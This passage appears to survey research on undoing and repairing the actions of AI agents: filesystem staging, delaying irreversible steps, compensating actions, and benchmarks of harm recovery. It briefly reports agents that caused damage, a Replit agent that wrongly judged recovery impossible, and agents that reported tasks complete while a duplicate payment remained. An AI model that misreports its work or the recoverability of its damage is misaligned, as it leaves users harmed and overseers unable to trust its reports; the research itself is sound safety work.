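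The experiment didn't test the final review either, because a program answered the prompts instead of a user. In the three remaining tasks, the user would have to find a fault in a list that the agent had read and judged harmless. A single review avoids the fatigue of constant prompts, but it could be long. In a separate speed test, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of questions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Most of this drop came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS required no questions. For files elsewhere, the average fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 questions and completed every task, so YoloFS requires fewer questions than some harnesses but not all.

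### Messages, payments and remote services

Rolling back a disk doesn't retrieve a leaked password, a sent message or a payment. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that remote services offer their own staging, treating each request as tentative until the client confirms it. Most services don't do this, because their designers expected people to send a modest number of deliberate, mostly correct requests.

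If a service doesn't delay an action, the agent's own system can. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes a program that holds back any action that can't be undone until the rest of the job has succeeded. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix lets it reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately, because Atomix can cancel them later, but keeps the confirmation e-mail in a queue. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail.

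Researchers testing Atomix abandoned jobs in five different ways, 100 times each, and counted the e-mails that went out when they shouldn't have. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid e-mails, while a system that relied on correcting mistakes afterwards sent 400. Both systems sent all 500 valid e-mails in a companion test. Two older methods also stopped every invalid e-mail but needed more code for each tool.

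The result depends on labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the e-mail tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages. Atomix also can't hold back a request that reaches a service by another route. Delaying a message doesn't work when the next step needs a reply. For example, an agent that must ask a plumber for a date has to send the message before it can put the visit in the calendar.

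If a job has two irreversible steps, such as two payments, and the first succeeds but the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report that the job is half done. Preventing this would require both payment services to support a shared commit.

### Compensating actions

Once an effect has reached the outside world, the remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund or a cancellation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on Sagas, a database technique from the 1980s that pairs each step of a job with an action to undo it. If a later step fails, the system runs the undo actions in reverse order. For example, an agent that rented a machine and then moved a website to it must move the website back before giving up the machine.

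Somebody has to supply the undo actions. *SagaLLM* (2025) records each step's inputs and results and uses them to reverse the work of several cooperating agents. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right undo action and its details, which the model may make up. The undo action could then cause a second error, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

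Once an action has run, it may also be too late to work out how to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which destroys the information needed to rebuild it. CoAgent therefore divides each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need, the second performs the action, and the third can reverse it. Payments and external e-mails have no third part, so CoAgent delays them until every agent ahead in the queue has finished.

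Even a successful compensating action can leave harm behind. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where a system reverses an effect but an outside consequence remains. If an agent books a meeting room by mistake and cancels the booking an hour later, the room is free again, but a colleague may already have bought a train ticket to the meeting.

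Sometimes no compensation exists. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history, and a security monitor stops the job. The monitor protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit. They argue that the system should have let the user choose which loss to accept. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't assume they can undo everything.

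An agent may not be able to tell whether there is anything to undo. Suppose the connection drops after a payment service charges a card but before the agent receives confirmation. The agent cannot tell whether the charge went through, so retrying may charge the customer twice, and issuing a refund may return money that was never taken. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this fault in 12 kinds of business task, and simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A service can prevent this if each request carries a unique key that it can use to identify repeats. But only three of the 12 services supported such keys, so adding them reduced the rate only to 45%.

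### BackBench and recovery after harm

Often there are several ways to repair damage, and people may disagree about which is best. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from a repair in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* and built BackBench, a test with 50 scenarios in five categories: lost access to a system, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of confidential staff data in a public chat channel. A good repair deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

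The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their choices. They used the answers to draw up eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness, the risk of new harm and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then rated 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but their priorities varied with the situation. For example, communication and the user's choices mattered more in cases about mental health support.

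Agreement between two people rating the same pair of plans was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans were equally popular overall, the two people would agree on about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values. Carelessness could also explain some of it, and kappa can't distinguish between the two causes.

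The repair system has one model write ten plans and another choose among them. In one version, the choosing model follows the eight criteria as written, and in the other, it is a small model trained on the 1,130 ratings. Human judges compared each version's repairs with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working without the system. They preferred the repairs from the version trained on ratings about 67% of the time and those from the version with written criteria about 61% of the time.

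Choosing among several plans helps, though the plain model still won about a third of its comparisons with the better version. The scores measure which repair people preferred, and that repair may still be incomplete. BackBench also tells the agent to repair the harm, so it doesn't test whether the agent would have noticed the harm.

### Whether the agent that did the damage should repair it

An agent that makes a mistake has a record of what it did, and agents correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that recovered from an error typically did so in about two steps, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often than an older Claude model. Stopping the agent after every error would interrupt many repairs it was about to make.

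Agents do much worse with errors they didn't catch at the time. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took runs in which agents had failed at long desktop tasks and restarted the same agents at various points after the decisive mistake. The agents noticed that something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 recovered in 22% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%.

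The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When the researchers restarted them 25 steps after the mistake, none of the six models recovered in any run. Many repaired only the visible symptom, such as a wrong figure in a draft post, and did not fix the faulty file it came from. These results exclude errors that agents fixed in time, because every original run had ended in failure.

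Handing the repair to a different agent doesn't solve the problem. In most of the tests in *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a model took over just after another model's mistake. The best of 12 models fully recovered in 16% of cases without help, and in 27% when told what the error was and how to repair it. Those percentages include some errors that nobody could have fixed. With repair instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered from 13 of 18 customer-service errors that had a known fix.

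A completed task is weak evidence that the agent fixed the original error. In one set of tests, models finished the task in 84 runs but left the error in place in 40 of them, including some where a duplicate payment remained.

An agent that takes over also needs an accurate record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested editing the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value when the wrong one was still in the system. The edit hid the need for a fix, and recovery fell from 50% to 44%.

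It is safest to leave as little of the repair as possible to any model's judgement. A filesystem can restore a snapshot mechanically and exactly. For cloud services, *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, in which a separate "Undo Agent" handles the repair using a list of every action taken. The agent that caused the damage should stop making changes and report what it did, but it shouldn't decide whether recovery is possible, a question the Replit agent got wrong.

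### Whether easy undo makes people careless

If users and developers know they can undo mistakes, they may take less care to avoid them. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) made this argument about word processors in *Alas I am Undone*. An undo command that works 99% of the time encourages people to experiment, so some of them will suffer permanent losses that they would have avoided without undo.

Some experimental evidence supports the first half of the argument. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, gave people a sliding puzzle and made only the undo command harder to use. People then planned more and found shorter solutions. They planned less when undo was easier, but extra moves in a puzzle do no harm.

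Whether carelessness outweighs the benefit of undo depends on how many mistakes undo can reverse. If it reverses a share c of harmful mistakes, and people make k times as many mistakes because they rely on it, the lasting harm is k × (1 − c) times what it was before. If undo reverses 99% of harmful mistakes, people would have to make more than 100 times as many to end up worse off. If it reverses 60%, the threshold is 2.5 times. This assumes that the mistakes undo can't reverse are no worse than the others, which is doubtful when they include payments and leaked passwords. Users who get used to undoing bad file edits may also become careless with email, where undo may not work.

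Bhatia and Neuman expect a similar effect on developers. If rollback is easy, a company may let its agent guess more often instead of asking, because most wrong guesses will be undone without a complaint. They call this a hypothesis and say nobody has measured it. They propose counting every rollback against the agent's record, even when it leaves no damage, much as airlines record near misses.
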